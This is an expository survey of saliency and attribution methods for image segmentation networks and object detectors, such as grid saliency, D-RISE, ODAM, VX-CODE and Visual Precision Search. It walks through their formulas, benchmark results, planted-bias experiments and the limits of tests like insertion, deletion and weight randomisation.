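Nobody knows exactly which context a network relies on in real photographs, so Hoyer and colleagues created images with a known bias. Each image showed a handwritten digit in front of two textures, one in the upper half and one in the lower. In the strongly biased version, a certain texture appeared if and only if a certain digit did. In the weakly biased version, the texture always accompanied that digit but sometimes appeared with other digits.

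They trained U-Nets to segment the digits and tested them on images without the bias. The networks did worse on the biased digit, which confirmed that they relied on the texture. A faithful map for that digit should therefore highlight the half with the planted texture.

The localisation score was the share of context saliency that fell in that half, so a map with evenly spread saliency would score about 0.5. Grid saliency scored above 0.9 for both strong and weak biases. Three gradient methods stayed close to 0.5: the input gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

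A second score measured how much saliency fell on the background. On this measure, integrated gradients detected the bias about as well as grid saliency, but it also gave high values for unbiased digits. Someone who did not already know which digit was biased would have to find a threshold that separates biased from unbiased digits.

This is better evidence than most attribution methods have, because the correct answer was known. However, the task suits coarse maps, since the planted texture fills half the image. The gradient methods also explained the average score over the digit, so cancellation may have contributed to their poor results, but the team did not examine this.

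Planting a texture behind nines also made the networks worse at segmenting fours. Grid saliency did not reveal this effect because its maps show only context that supports a class, not context that counts against it.

### Riders, bicycles and a cow

The team then applied grid saliency to 500 street photographs from the Cityscapes driving dataset and added up the saliency on each kind of object. Bicycles received 22% of the context saliency for correctly labelled riders, but only 10% when the network mistook riders for persons, while the share on buildings rose from 11% to 24%. Similarly, bicycles received 3% for correctly labelled persons and 18% for persons mistaken for riders.

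These results fit the idea that the network recognises riders partly by their bicycles. They do not show that a lack of attention to bicycles caused the errors, because the misclassified riders may have had less of a bicycle visible beside them. The samples were also fairly small, with 160 images for the correctly classified riders and 67 for the misclassified ones.

A photograph from another dataset gives more direct evidence, but only for one case. The network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and grid saliency highlighted the context responsible. When the team removed that context, the network labelled the cow correctly.

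### What to put in place of the context

Like the deletion test, replacing the context with a flat colour gives the network images unlike those it was trained on. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional classifiers sometimes respond to the pattern of the masking instead of the remaining image. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), Sridhar, Xue and Wong describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

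Both papers studied classifiers, but the same objection applies to grid saliency. Some of the context it restores may matter only because it makes the image look normal again. In the digit experiments, Hoyer and colleagues tried five shades of grey and kept the one that harmed the prediction least. This probably reduces the problem without removing it.

The replacement can also add information. In *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) searched for a minimal region from which the network could still reproduce its mask, even if parts of the object were missing. In everyday photographs, this region had about a fifth as many pixels as the object and lay mostly along its contours, which they suggest the network relies on. But the rest of the image was black, and the maps were fine enough to trace the object's outline, so the network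 may partly have responded to the shape of the map itself.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, presented PdCR, which replaces one small patch of context at a time with patches from other real images instead of flat colours. It averages the effect of 50 replacements on the Dice score, which measures how well two masks overlap. The pasted patches can still create unnatural edges, but most of the image stays intact.

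Unlike grid saliency, PdCR can also find harmful context. For a U-Net that outlines skin lesions, replacing a patch lowered the Dice score in the chosen region for 14.5% of patches and raised it for 14.8%. The other 11 models also had substantial shares of both kinds of patch. Some of this balance may be noise, because replacing a patch with no real effect could raise or lower the score by chance. Jiang and colleagues also note that a patch that harms one region may help another.

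### When a good map leaves the object

Medical researchers often treat a map that stays on the target as evidence that the network can be trusted. In *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis*, Asare, Nguyen and Bagci (2025) trained a U-Net to outline polyps in colonoscopy images. They summed the scores over the predicted polyp, applied Grad-CAM to the final decoder layer, and found that the maps lay on the polyps. This is weak evidence that the network ignored the rest of the image, because maps from late layers tend to resemble the mask anyway. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) reports that such maps from the last decoder layers of a U-Net were uninformative.

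*PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) counts how often the highest point of a Grad-CAM map falls inside the skin lesion, instead of judging the maps by eye. For a U-Net, this happened in 510 of 519 images. The paper takes this as a sign that the network relies on the lesion rather than on hair or ruler marks, but the location of one peak cannot rule out other influences.

It also doesn't explain the transformer-based model that the paper proposes. Grad-CAM methods may work poorly on such models. Hasany and colleagues kept only the area that Seg-Grad-CAM highlighted in abdominal scans, then had each model segment what was left. The new mask matched the model's original with a Dice score of 0.43 for a U-Net and 0.10 for TransUNet, which is partly a transformer.

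*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) tested maps by hiding the most highlighted fifth of the object's pixels and measuring how far the average class probability in the object fell. Occlusion did best on this test, perhaps because it builds its maps in much the same way. Position-aware gradient maps were faster and more stable. An insertion test favoured broad maps. On one dataset, Seg-Grad-CAM scored 0.281 and occlusion 0.097.

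The benchmark also hides the most highlighted pixels outside the object and counts any resulting change in the prediction against the map. Like the pointing game, it therefore penalises maps for highlighting context that the network uses, such as a rider's bicycle.

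## Explaining one detected object among many, from 2020

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class label and a confidence score. A street photograph may produce dozens of boxes, several for the same class, so an explanation has to account for one box instead of the whole image. Hiding part of the image can change both the position of a box and its class.

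### From thousands of boxes to a few

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, divide the work of a typical detector into four steps:

1. A convolutional backbone turns the image into feature maps.
2. The detector lays a dense grid of boxes of various sizes and shapes over these maps. The boxes, or a selection of them, become its proposals.
3. One component adjusts the coordinates of each proposal, and another estimates how likely each class is.
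4. The detector discards proposals with low confidence and removes duplicates.

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN use a small network in the second step to select boxes that probably contain an object of some kind. One-stage detectors skip this selection. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000 proposals, whereas the one-stage detector RetinaNet has 163,206.

Many proposals cover the same object. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which goes through the boxes of one class from most to least confident. It drops any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one, usually when their intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.5.

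In YOLOv3, another one-stage detector, a proposal consists of 85 numbers. Four are coordinates and 80 are probabilities for the classes in COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The remaining number is the objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any class. Faster R-CNN's final output does not include an objectness score.

### Early explanations of SSD

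Some of the first attempts to explain a detector used SSD, a one-stage model whose common version produces up to 8,732 detections per image. *Explain to Fix* (Gudovskiy, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2018) explained the score of a single detection by using gradients to approximate the Shapley value of each image region.

They also explained objects that SSD had missed. They lowered the confidence threshold from 50% to 1% and chose the extra candidate that best overlapped the labelled object. SSD had given one such object, a bus partly hidden by a car, a confidence of 48%. The map marked the car as evidence against the bus.

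Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, passed scores through SSD from the output to the pixels. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, report that this method explained the box's position as well as its class.

Both methods need access to the network's internals, and a method that works inside one detector may fail in another. Grad-CAM fails on YOLOv3 because it averages gradients over all positions in a channel. In YOLOv3's last layer, a single channel can hold the "person" probability for every position in the image. The gradient for one detected person is non-zero at only one position, but the averaging applies it to the whole channel, so the map highlights every person in the image.

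### How D-RISE scores a masked image

In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) explained detections without using the detector's internals. Their method, D-RISE, adapts the random masking of RISE to detectors. RISE can weight each mask by the classifier's score for the masked image, but a detector returns a new set of proposals for each masked image, and these may not include the box to be explained.

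D-RISE therefore measures how similar each new proposal is to the target detection. It writes both as a list of box coordinates $L$, class probabilities $P$ and objectness $O$. The similarity between the target $d_t$ and a proposal $d_j$ is

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

The first factor compares the boxes. The second is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities, which equals 1 when the lists are proportional. The third is the proposal's own objectness. Because the formula multiplies the factors, one low value makes the product low.

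For each mask $M_i$, D-RISE keeps only the best match, and uses its similarity as the mask's weight. The map is the weighted sum of the masks:

$$w_i = \max_j s(d_t, d_j^{\,i}), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

Suppose that the target box has corners at (0, 0) and (100, 100), and that the detector returns two proposals for one masked image:

| Proposal | Box overlap (IoU) | Class similarity | Objectness | Score |
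|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, 120, 100) | 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.667 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0, 100, 60) | 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.456 |

The second proposal scores highest, so the mask's weight is 0.456. D-RISE adds 0.456 to every pixel the mask left fully visible, and proportionally less to pixels it partly darkened.

Without the objectness factor, which is left out for Faster R-CNN, the first proposal in this example would win instead, by 0.60 to 0.57. Objectness also adds information that the class factor lacks, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the probabilities. A proposal with probabilities of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat" matches a dog as well as one with 0.06 and 0.03.

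### Results on COCO

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with the input gradient and Grad-CAM on YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation images. They used the objects' labelled outlines for the pointing game. In the insertion and deletion tests, they tracked the similarity score instead of a class probability.

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
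|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.046 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.076 |
| D-RISE | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.044 |

D-RISE did best on all three measures, but its lead over the gradient on deletion is very small. The comparison also favours D-RISE, because it builds its maps from the same similarity score that the insertion and deletion tests track, while the two baselines explained only the class probability. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that detector versions of RISE and LIME also explain the class but not the location. LIME fits a weighted sum to a model's scores on masked images.

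D-RISE also passed the weight-randomization test, in which its maps became unintelligible.

In a user study, 32 people compared pairs of D-RISE maps, one for YOLOv3 and one for YOLOv3-Tiny, a smaller and much less accurate detector. The pairs covered 242 objects that both detectors had found correctly, so the participants could not tell the models apart by their mistakes. They preferred the YOLOv3 map in 50.2% of cases and the YOLOv3-Tiny map in 27.4%.

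Petsiuk and colleagues present this as evidence about trust. It suggests that the maps carry some information about a detector's quality, although people favoured the weaker model or neither in nearly half of their answers. It is not evidence of faithfulness, because people may prefer maps that cover the object neatly.

### Evidence outside the box

A map of important regions adds information to a detector's box, because those regions often differ from the box. Some cover only a small part of it. D-RISE highlighted the logo on a laptop, and the face of a cat more than its body. Other regions lie outside the box, such as the ski poles for a pair of skis and the tap above a sink.

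To see whether such cases were typical, Petsiuk and colleagues cropped the map around every detection of a class, resized the crops and averaged them. For people, the average was brightest on the upper body. For giraffes, importance was spread over the whole animal. For sinks, the average was bright above the bounding box. The team then realised that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, though the detector had apparently learned to use it.

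Averages can hide rare model behavior, such as relying on a watermark that appears in only a few photographs. The team therefore also clustered the maps of each class, but the most unusual difference they found was that objects faced left in one cluster and right in another.

### A dot in the corner

The team next planted a bias to see whether the maps would reveal it. In every COCO image with a fire hydrant, they put a blue dot at the top-left corner of the hydrant's box, and in those with a stop sign, they put a yellow dot at the top-right corner of the sign's box. They then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.

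On ordinary test images without dots, mean average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell in relative terms by 10.96% for fire hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs. It did not fall for other classes. The detector had evidently come to rely on the dots to some extent, though it could still find most hydrants without them.

Moving the dot affected both what the detector found and where it drew the box. A dot on empty background could produce a false hydrant, and D-RISE highlighted the dot as the cause. A dot inside a real hydrant's box made the predicted box narrower. In another image, the detector correctly found a stop sign but also mistook a blue sign below it for another. The map for the false stop sign highlighted the yellow dot, while the map for the real one did not depend on it. The average map for hydrants had a bright spot in the top-left corner, which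 could have alerted a developer who did not know about the dots.

This experiment resembles the one with planted textures behind handwritten digits, but the evidence is weaker because the team showed examples and averages without scoring the maps. We therefore don't know how often D-RISE would miss the dot. In one ambiguous example, the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle with the dot moved away. The team attributes the error to the hydrant's bottle-like top in the main text, but writes in the caption that the map correctly points to the dot.

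### Missed objects and wrong boxes

D-RISE can explain a box that the detector did not output, such as one around a backpack it missed. The user supplies the box's coordinates and a class, and D-RISE completes the target by setting the objectness and the probability of that class to 1. Classifiers rarely need this step because they score every class, whereas a detector returns no detection for an object it misses.

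Gradient methods can start from candidates that the detector discarded, as Gudovskiy and colleagues had already done with SSD. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that these methods cannot explain missed objects because they have no detection to start from. D-RISE is still more flexible, because its target need not coincide with any candidate.

When the detector missed a backpack, the map still highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the detector recognised the straps as useful evidence and that the failure probably came later, for example during non-maximum suppression. If the map had highlighted no relevant region, they would have suspected that the detector never learned the necessary features. Truong and colleagues similarly suggest that the features of a missed bench were too weak to affect the final decision.

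A map made only from inputs and outputs cannot separate these possibilities. Miller and colleagues looked inside two detectors to find the step at which each COCO object was lost. They counted an object as lost if no final detection had the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with its labelled box. Faster R-CNN lost 28.8% of objects and RetinaNet 32.7%, for the following reasons:

| Reason for the loss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
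|---|---|---|
| No proposal covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Adjusting the coordinates spoiled a good box | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier labelled every good box as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Duplicate removal discarded a correct detection | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Non-maximum suppression may therefore explain why the backpack was missed, but it is probably not the most likely cause. In the detectors that Miller and colleagues tested, it was more common for the detector to have a suitable box but classify its contents as background. YOLOv3 may differ, since they did not test it.

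When a detector mislabels an object or misplaces its box, D-RISE can make one map for the detector's answer and another for the correct answer, then subtract one from the other. In one photograph, the predicted box for an umbrella was too large, and the difference between the maps showed that the handle had stretched the box. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) gives a similar case, in which a towel-covered chair stretched the box around a person.

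This comparison distinguishes two kinds of error in the output, but it does not identify which part of the network caused them. Miller and colleagues found that the classifier was responsible for most badly placed boxes. Often a better box existed, but the classifier gave it a lower confidence score than a worse one, so duplicate removal discarded the better box. A difference map cannot show whether this happened with the umbrella.

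An object's surroundings often seem to contribute to a wrong label. Truong and colleagues attribute the mislabelling of a bed as a couch to the context outside the bed, and *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* attributes the mislabelling of a horse as a bird partly to a nearby tree. But people can interpret the same saliency map differently. In their text, Petsiuk and colleagues attribute YOLOv3's mislabelling of a television as a microwave to the surrounding context, but in their caption they attribute it to the resemblance between the two appliances' panels.

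Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, tested explanation maps on COCO objects that Grounding DINO, a newer detector that accepts text descriptions, had missed or mislabelled. They revealed only the regions that a map ranked highest and checked whether the detector then found the object and labelled it correctly. Using D-RISE maps corrected 26.94% of the missed objects and 50.26% of the mislabelled ones. Using a method that searches directly for helpful regions corrected 41.33% and 69.73%, respectively.

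The search has an advantage in this test because it optimises nearly what the test measures. Still, hiding part of the image corrected the label for more than two-thirds of the mislabelled objects. This suggests that something else in the picture had interfered, and is more direct evidence than a heat map over a tree.

### The cost of 5,000 masks

Petsiuk and colleagues normally used 5,000 masks per image. On a V100, a powerful graphics processor at the time, this took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. D-RISE can use the same runs to explain every detection in an image, because it can compare the same proposals with several targets. The average maps for YOLOv3 covered 40,000 images, which would take a single V100 about 32 days. Zhao and Chan (2023) report in *ODAM* that D-RISE took about three minutes per image on another detector, while their own gradient method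 took two milliseconds per detection.

The quality of the map depends on the size of the mask cells. Zhao and Chan found that a grid of 16 by 16 cells worked better for a baseball bat than for the much larger person holding it. A finer grid can follow smaller details, but Petsiuk and colleagues note that it leaves speckles without more masks. Truong and colleagues add that the best cell size depends on the size of the important regions, which nobody knows in advance, and that a rectangular grid suits rectangular objects best.

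Zhao and Chan also object that D-RISE combines the class and the box in one map. The score falls by the same amount whether hiding a region reduces the box overlap to 0.6 or the class similarity to 0.6, as long as the other is unchanged. The map therefore doesn't show whether a ski pole helps the detector recognise skis or find where they end.

The best match may also come from different objects under different masks. Suppose two people stand close together and a mask hides the one whose box D-RISE is explaining. The neighbour's box has the right class and may overlap the target box by, say, 0.3, so the mask still gets some weight. The neighbour's pixels then gain importance, although they had nothing to do with the original detection.

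*Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026) adapts LIME to address this problem in drone images of seals and penguins, which often gather in dense groups. It matches a box to the target animal only if the box has the same class and overlaps the target by more than a set threshold. If no box qualifies, the score for that animal is zero. This should prevent most switches to another animal, though a close neighbour could still pass the threshold.

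In one image, a detector mistook black ice for a seal, and Det-LIME's map highlighted dark, high-contrast textures inside the box. On the seal images, the highest point of the map fell inside the labelled box for 92.42% of detections, compared with 31.34% for the best older LIME variant. But Det-LIME multiplies its scores by a factor that shrinks with distance from the centre of the box, leaving about 22% of the score at the corners. It also multiplies each region's score by the share of the region inside the box, so a region wholly outside gets zero. This weighting partly explains the high hit rate, and it would have prevented the method from finding the tap above the sink.

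## Faster explanations of detectors and the tests they face, from 2022

D-RISE explains one image by running the detector on thousands of randomly masked copies of it. Gradient methods need only a forward and a backward pass, but one of them, Grad-CAM, cannot separate one object from others of the same class. From 2022, methods such as SSGrad-CAM and ODAM solved this by keeping track of where in the image each gradient occurs. Other researchers still masked parts of the image, but they replaced random masking with a search for a small set of regions that is enough to produce the detection.

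### Gradients that stay with one object

Suppose an image contains two identical objects and a feature map has one cell for each, with values (1, 1). The score to explain is that of the first detection, which depends only on the first cell, so the gradients are (1, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradients into a channel weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by it. The result is (0.5, 0.5), so both objects look equally important.

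In ODAM, Zhao and Chan multiply each feature value by the gradient at its own position instead, which gives (1, 0). The full formula is

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big) \circ A^k\Big)$$

where $Y$ is the target, $A^k$ is a feature map, $\circ$ multiplies values at matching positions, and $\Phi$ smooths the gradients over an area that depends on the size of the object. Seg-XRes-CAM does much the same for segmentation. Smoothing reduces noise but can let some importance leak to a neighbour. If it turned the gradients into (0.8, 0.2), the second object would get 0.2.

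ODAM can explain the class score or any of the four box coordinates, so unlike D-RISE, it can show separately what influenced the label and what influenced each side of the box. In Zhao and Chan's examples, class maps were usually brightest near the middle of the object and coordinate maps near its edges. When a detector misplaced the right side of a surfboard's box, the map for that coordinate highlighted a person's leg in one case and the horizon in another. Zhao and Chan did not test whether removing the leg or the horizon improved the box.

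ODAM is also much faster than D-RISE. It takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, so it could explain 50 detections in about a tenth of a second, compared with about 3 minutes for D-RISE.

Two other methods from 2023 also use gradients. *G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weights and multiplies the feature maps by a Gaussian, a smooth bump centred on the detected object. It takes about half a second per object. On COCO, 67.1% of the map's total importance fell inside the labelled box, compared with 18.4% for D-RISE. But as with Det-LIME's distance weighting, the Gaussian itself guarantees much of this result.

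In *ODSmoothGrad*, Gwon and Howell (2023) computed pixel gradients for the class and for each box coordinate, then averaged them over 20 noisy copies of the image. They tested whether, for example, the map for the left side of the box overlapped the left third of the object's outline. It often did, but they did not test whether hiding the highlighted pixels moved the box.

### Telling people apart in a crowd

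Zhao and Chan also tested how well people could tell which object a map explains. They used photographs from CrowdHuman, which show about 23 people each. Participants saw the map for one detection and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. They chose correctly for 94.0% of the ODAM maps, 60.7% of the D-RISE maps and 14.2% of the Grad-CAM maps. Each figure comes from ten participants, who judged 15 images each.

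D-RISE is at a disadvantage on the CrowdHuman photographs because every object in them belongs to the same class, so the class part of its similarity score barely helps to tell detections apart. In an automatic test on this dataset, the brightest point of a D-RISE map fell inside the right box only 1.5% of the time. Yet participants found the right person from 60.7% of the maps, which suggests that the brightest point is a poor summary of a noisy map.

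If the maps distinguish overlapping people, they should help a detector remove duplicates. Ordinary non-maximum suppression identifies duplicates only by how much boxes overlap, so it can delete the box of a person who stands behind someone else. Zhao and Chan's version also compares the two boxes' ODAM maps. It keeps an overlapping box if the correlation between the maps is at most 0.2, and drops a box with little overlap if the correlation exceeds 0.8.

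They combined this rule with a change to training, which rewarded the detector for producing similar maps for boxes on the same person and different maps for different people. FCOS, a one-stage detector, then found 75.1% of the heavily overlapped people instead of 61.6%, but its time per image rose from 0.114 to 0.178 seconds. For Faster R-CNN, the share of these people found rose from 64.2% to 68.2%. The new rule accounted for most of the improvement in FCOS, but without the change to training it also let through more false detections.

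The same training made the maps slightly less faithful, lowering ODAM's insertion score from 50.33 to 46.66. Zhao and Chan suggest that a map has to leave out context to separate objects well. This conflicts with faithfulness because a detector may recognise a person partly from the people around them, and a faithful map should then include those neighbours.

### Searching for enough evidence

Gradients cannot show which parts of an image are enough for a detection, so researchers start from a blank image and restore regions until the detector finds the object again.

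*VX-CODE*, the method introduced in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, takes into account that regions can matter jointly. Let $f(S)$ be the similarity between the original detection and the best match when only the patches in $S$ are visible, and let $v(S) = f(S) - f(\emptyset)$. The interaction between patches $a$ and $b$ is

$$I(a,b) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\})$$

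Suppose a person's head and legs each raise the similarity by 0.1 when shown alone, because the detector draws a box around only that part. If showing both raises it by 0.7, their interaction is 0.5. A method that scores patches one at a time would miss most of their combined effect.

VX-CODE restores the patch that raises $f$ the most, then the patch that raises it most in combination with the first, and so on. It can also start from the full image and remove patches in the order that lowers $f$ fastest. Adding one patch at a time can start badly when no single patch looks useful on its own. For a mug, this version missed the rim and handle, but adding two patches at once found them early.

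Testing pairs is slow because an 8 by 8 grid has 64 patches, which makes 2,016 pairs to try at the first step. On 50 detections by DETR, a transformer-based detector, the search took 768 seconds per detection. Two shortcuts cut this to 96 seconds with almost no change in the scores. The search combines only the 30 most promising patches, and it adds patches one at a time once a tenth of them are in place. For objects that fill up to a fifth of the image, VX-CODE also saves time by testing only patches near the box, so it cannot find distant context for them.

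The following scores are for 1,000 detections per detector on COCO. SSGrad-CAM++ is a 2024 successor to SSGrad-CAM. The VX-CODE figures are for adding or removing three patches at once.

| Method | DETR insertion (higher is better) | DETR deletion (lower is better) | Faster R-CNN insertion | Faster R-CNN deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.535 | 0.311 | 0.648 | 0.293 |
| ODAM | 0.659 | 0.150 | 0.854 | 0.148 |
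| D-RISE | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.867 | 0.152 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871 | 0.114 | 0.900 | 0.126 |
| VX-CODE | 0.909 | 0.052 | 0.922 | 0.067 |

ODAM's insertion score is much lower on DETR than on Faster R-CNN, so a gradient method that works on a convolutional detector may do worse on a transformer. EIVE, from June 2026, is designed specifically for transformer detectors.

### Grounding DINO, Florence-2 and the cost of a search

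Chen and colleagues developed a similar search, Visual Precision Search, for detectors that accept text. It divides the image into about 100 superpixels, which are irregular regions that follow visible edges. For a set $S$ of visible regions, let $g(S)$ be the highest value, over all the detector's boxes, of the overlap with the target box times the confidence in the target class. The search builds up a set that makes

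$$F(S) = g(S) + 1 - g(V \setminus S)$$

large, where $V$ is the set of all regions. A good set therefore lets the detector find the object when nothing else is visible, and makes it fail when only the rest of the image is visible.

With Grounding DINO on COCO, the search had an insertion score of 0.546, compared with 0.441 for D-RISE and 0.310 for ODAM. Chen and colleagues attribute ODAM's low score to the way the detector mixes text and image information, which would also affect the gradients, but they did not test this explanation.

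They also tried Florence-2, a model that writes boxes and labels as text and gives no confidence scores, so the search had to rely on box overlap alone. Its insertion score was only slightly better than D-RISE's (0.776 against 0.748), but its deletion score, where lower is better, was about half of D-RISE's (0.048 against 0.097). D-RISE's maps for Florence-2 were diffuse, so removing their highest-ranked regions broke the detection more slowly.

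Visual Precision Search tests 100 candidates for the first region, 99 for the second and so on, for a total of 5,050. Each candidate needs one run with the set visible and one with it hidden, so each detection takes 10,100 runs. Doubling the number of regions would roughly quadruple the number of runs.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by not rescoring every region at every step. It scores all remaining regions once and accepts the best one. It then compares the other regions' gains with the best one's, discards very weak regions, sets moderate ones aside for a later round, and retests only the strongest. When the retested regions' gains become too small, it starts a new round.

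| Method on Grounding DINO, COCO | Regions | Detector runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | random masks | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| Visual Precision Search | 50 | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.038 |
| Visual Precision Search | 100 | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin | 50 | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 |
| PhaseWin | 100 | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 |

With 50 regions, PhaseWin beat D-RISE on insertion using about a ninth of the runs. The case for using PhaseWin with 100 regions is weaker, because the ordinary search with 50 regions scored slightly better on both measures and took fewer runs. But for objects that Grounding DINO had missed, PhaseWin with 100 regions corrected 44.44% of the misses, compared with 41.33% for the full search.

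Gu and colleagues also dispute the theory behind Visual Precision Search. Chen and colleagues argue that $F$ has diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less when more regions are already visible. If so, a classical theorem guarantees that adding the best region at each step reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. But $F$ cannot have diminishing returns except in a trivial case. Adding a region $e$ to an empty set changes $F$ by

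$$\big[g(\{e\}) - g(\emptyset)\big] + \big[g(V) - g(V \setminus \{e\})\big]$$

and adding $e$ last, after all other regions, changes $F$ by exactly the same amount. If the gain can never grow along the way and ends where it started, it must be constant. $F$ would then be a plain sum of separate values for each region, with no joint effects at all. The guarantee therefore does not apply to detections that depend on combinations such as a head and legs. The measured scores are unaffected, and PhaseWin offers a guarantee of its own under different assumptions about how evidence accumulates.

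A month later, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, looked for a better starting point for the step-by-step search. One of their methods, TRACE, samples random sets of a fixed number of regions and keeps the sets with the highest target scores. In the next round, it draws regions from those sets more often. The step-by-step search then starts with regions from the best set rather than from an empty set.

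The tests covered image classifiers and models that answer questions about images, but not detectors. For ResNet-101, a standard classifier, starting from TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 and cut the number of runs from about 4,080 to 3,730. But the deletion score got worse, rising from 0.130 to 0.142, probably because TRACE chooses sets by how well they support the prediction on their own, without checking what happens when they are removed.

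### A search that optimises its own test

All these searches add or remove regions to change the detector's score as fast as possible, and the insertion and deletion tests measure how fast that score changes. A high test score therefore shows that the search works, but it is weaker evidence that the search's maps explain the detector better than other maps do.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment to justify their formula, but it also provides evidence of how strong this effect is. When they dropped the part of $F$ that rewards breaking the detection, the search no longer optimised deletion, and the deletion score on Grounding DINO worsened from 0.038 to 0.080 while insertion hardly changed. When they dropped the other part, the search no longer optimised insertion, and the insertion score fell from 0.546 to 0.363 while deletion stayed at 0.038.

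VX-CODE has a further advantage because it uses a different ranking for each test, one built by adding patches and the other by removing them, while the other methods use a single map for both. The two rankings can differ noticeably. For one surfboard, the map from adding patches included the surrounding sea, while the map from removing patches covered only the board. Both maps may be right, since the sea could help the detector recognise a partly visible board but make little difference once the whole board is in view.

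VX-CODE searches for a high insertion score, but on PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN it reached 0.850, below SSGrad-CAM++ at 0.890. A step-by-step search can miss a better set because an early choice constrains all later ones.

The choice of score also affects comparisons between methods that do not search. Zhao and Chan tracked the detector's confidence, which their ODAM maps explain, and found that ODAM beat D-RISE on insertion by 50.33 to 43.35. The VX-CODE comparison tracked the similarity score that D-RISE uses to build its maps, and D-RISE beat ODAM on both detectors. The two comparisons also used different detectors and differed in other details, so the change of score may not fully explain the reversal.

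Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. On Grounding DINO, Visual Precision Search has an insertion score of 0.546 in its own paper and 0.946 in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*. Much of the gap probably comes from the latter paper's similarity formula, which ignores the detector's confidence. Under that formula, VX-CODE scored higher than Visual Precision Search on 100 detections, with 0.962 for insertion. But VX-CODE optimises this formula, whereas Visual Precision Search optimises a different one.

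### Detectors with random weights

The weight-randomization test does not depend on insertion or deletion scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied it to Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, using 15 images. They tested Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and versions of both that average over noisy copies of the image. They made saliency maps for box coordinates as well as classes.

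The results depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. Maps for EfficientDet-D0 passed with few problems whichever method produced them. The paper states that all the methods pass, but it also finds that Faster R-CNN fails on visual inspection of the maps, and it does not reconcile the two findings. The test used too few images to rank the detectors with confidence. The results suggest that a method that passes on one detector needs to be tested again on the next. They also fit Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the outcome of a randomization test depends partly on the task, since Guided Backpropagation had failed the original test on classifiers.

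Developers of newer methods ran their own checks, comparing maps before and after randomizing the detector. For VX-CODE on DETR, the rank correlation between these maps was close to zero over 100 detections. Zhao and Chan show an example in which ODAM's map changed completely, but the randomized detector's predictions were also completely wrong, so the map may have changed simply because it explained a different box. A useless method that always highlighted the middle of the predicted box would also pass such a test.

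### Whether the maps help people

Zhao and Chan asked 40 participants to rank four maps by how reasonably each explained a correct detection. They ranked the newer ODAM first in 53.8% of the answers and D-RISE first in 35.1%. Like the earlier user study of D-RISE, this measures only how convincing a map looks.

The task of finding the right person in a crowd is more informative because each answer was either right or wrong. The results show that people can tell from an ODAM map which object it refers to. This has limited practical use, since the detector already draws a box around that object. It is less clear whether the maps help people predict when a detector will fail.

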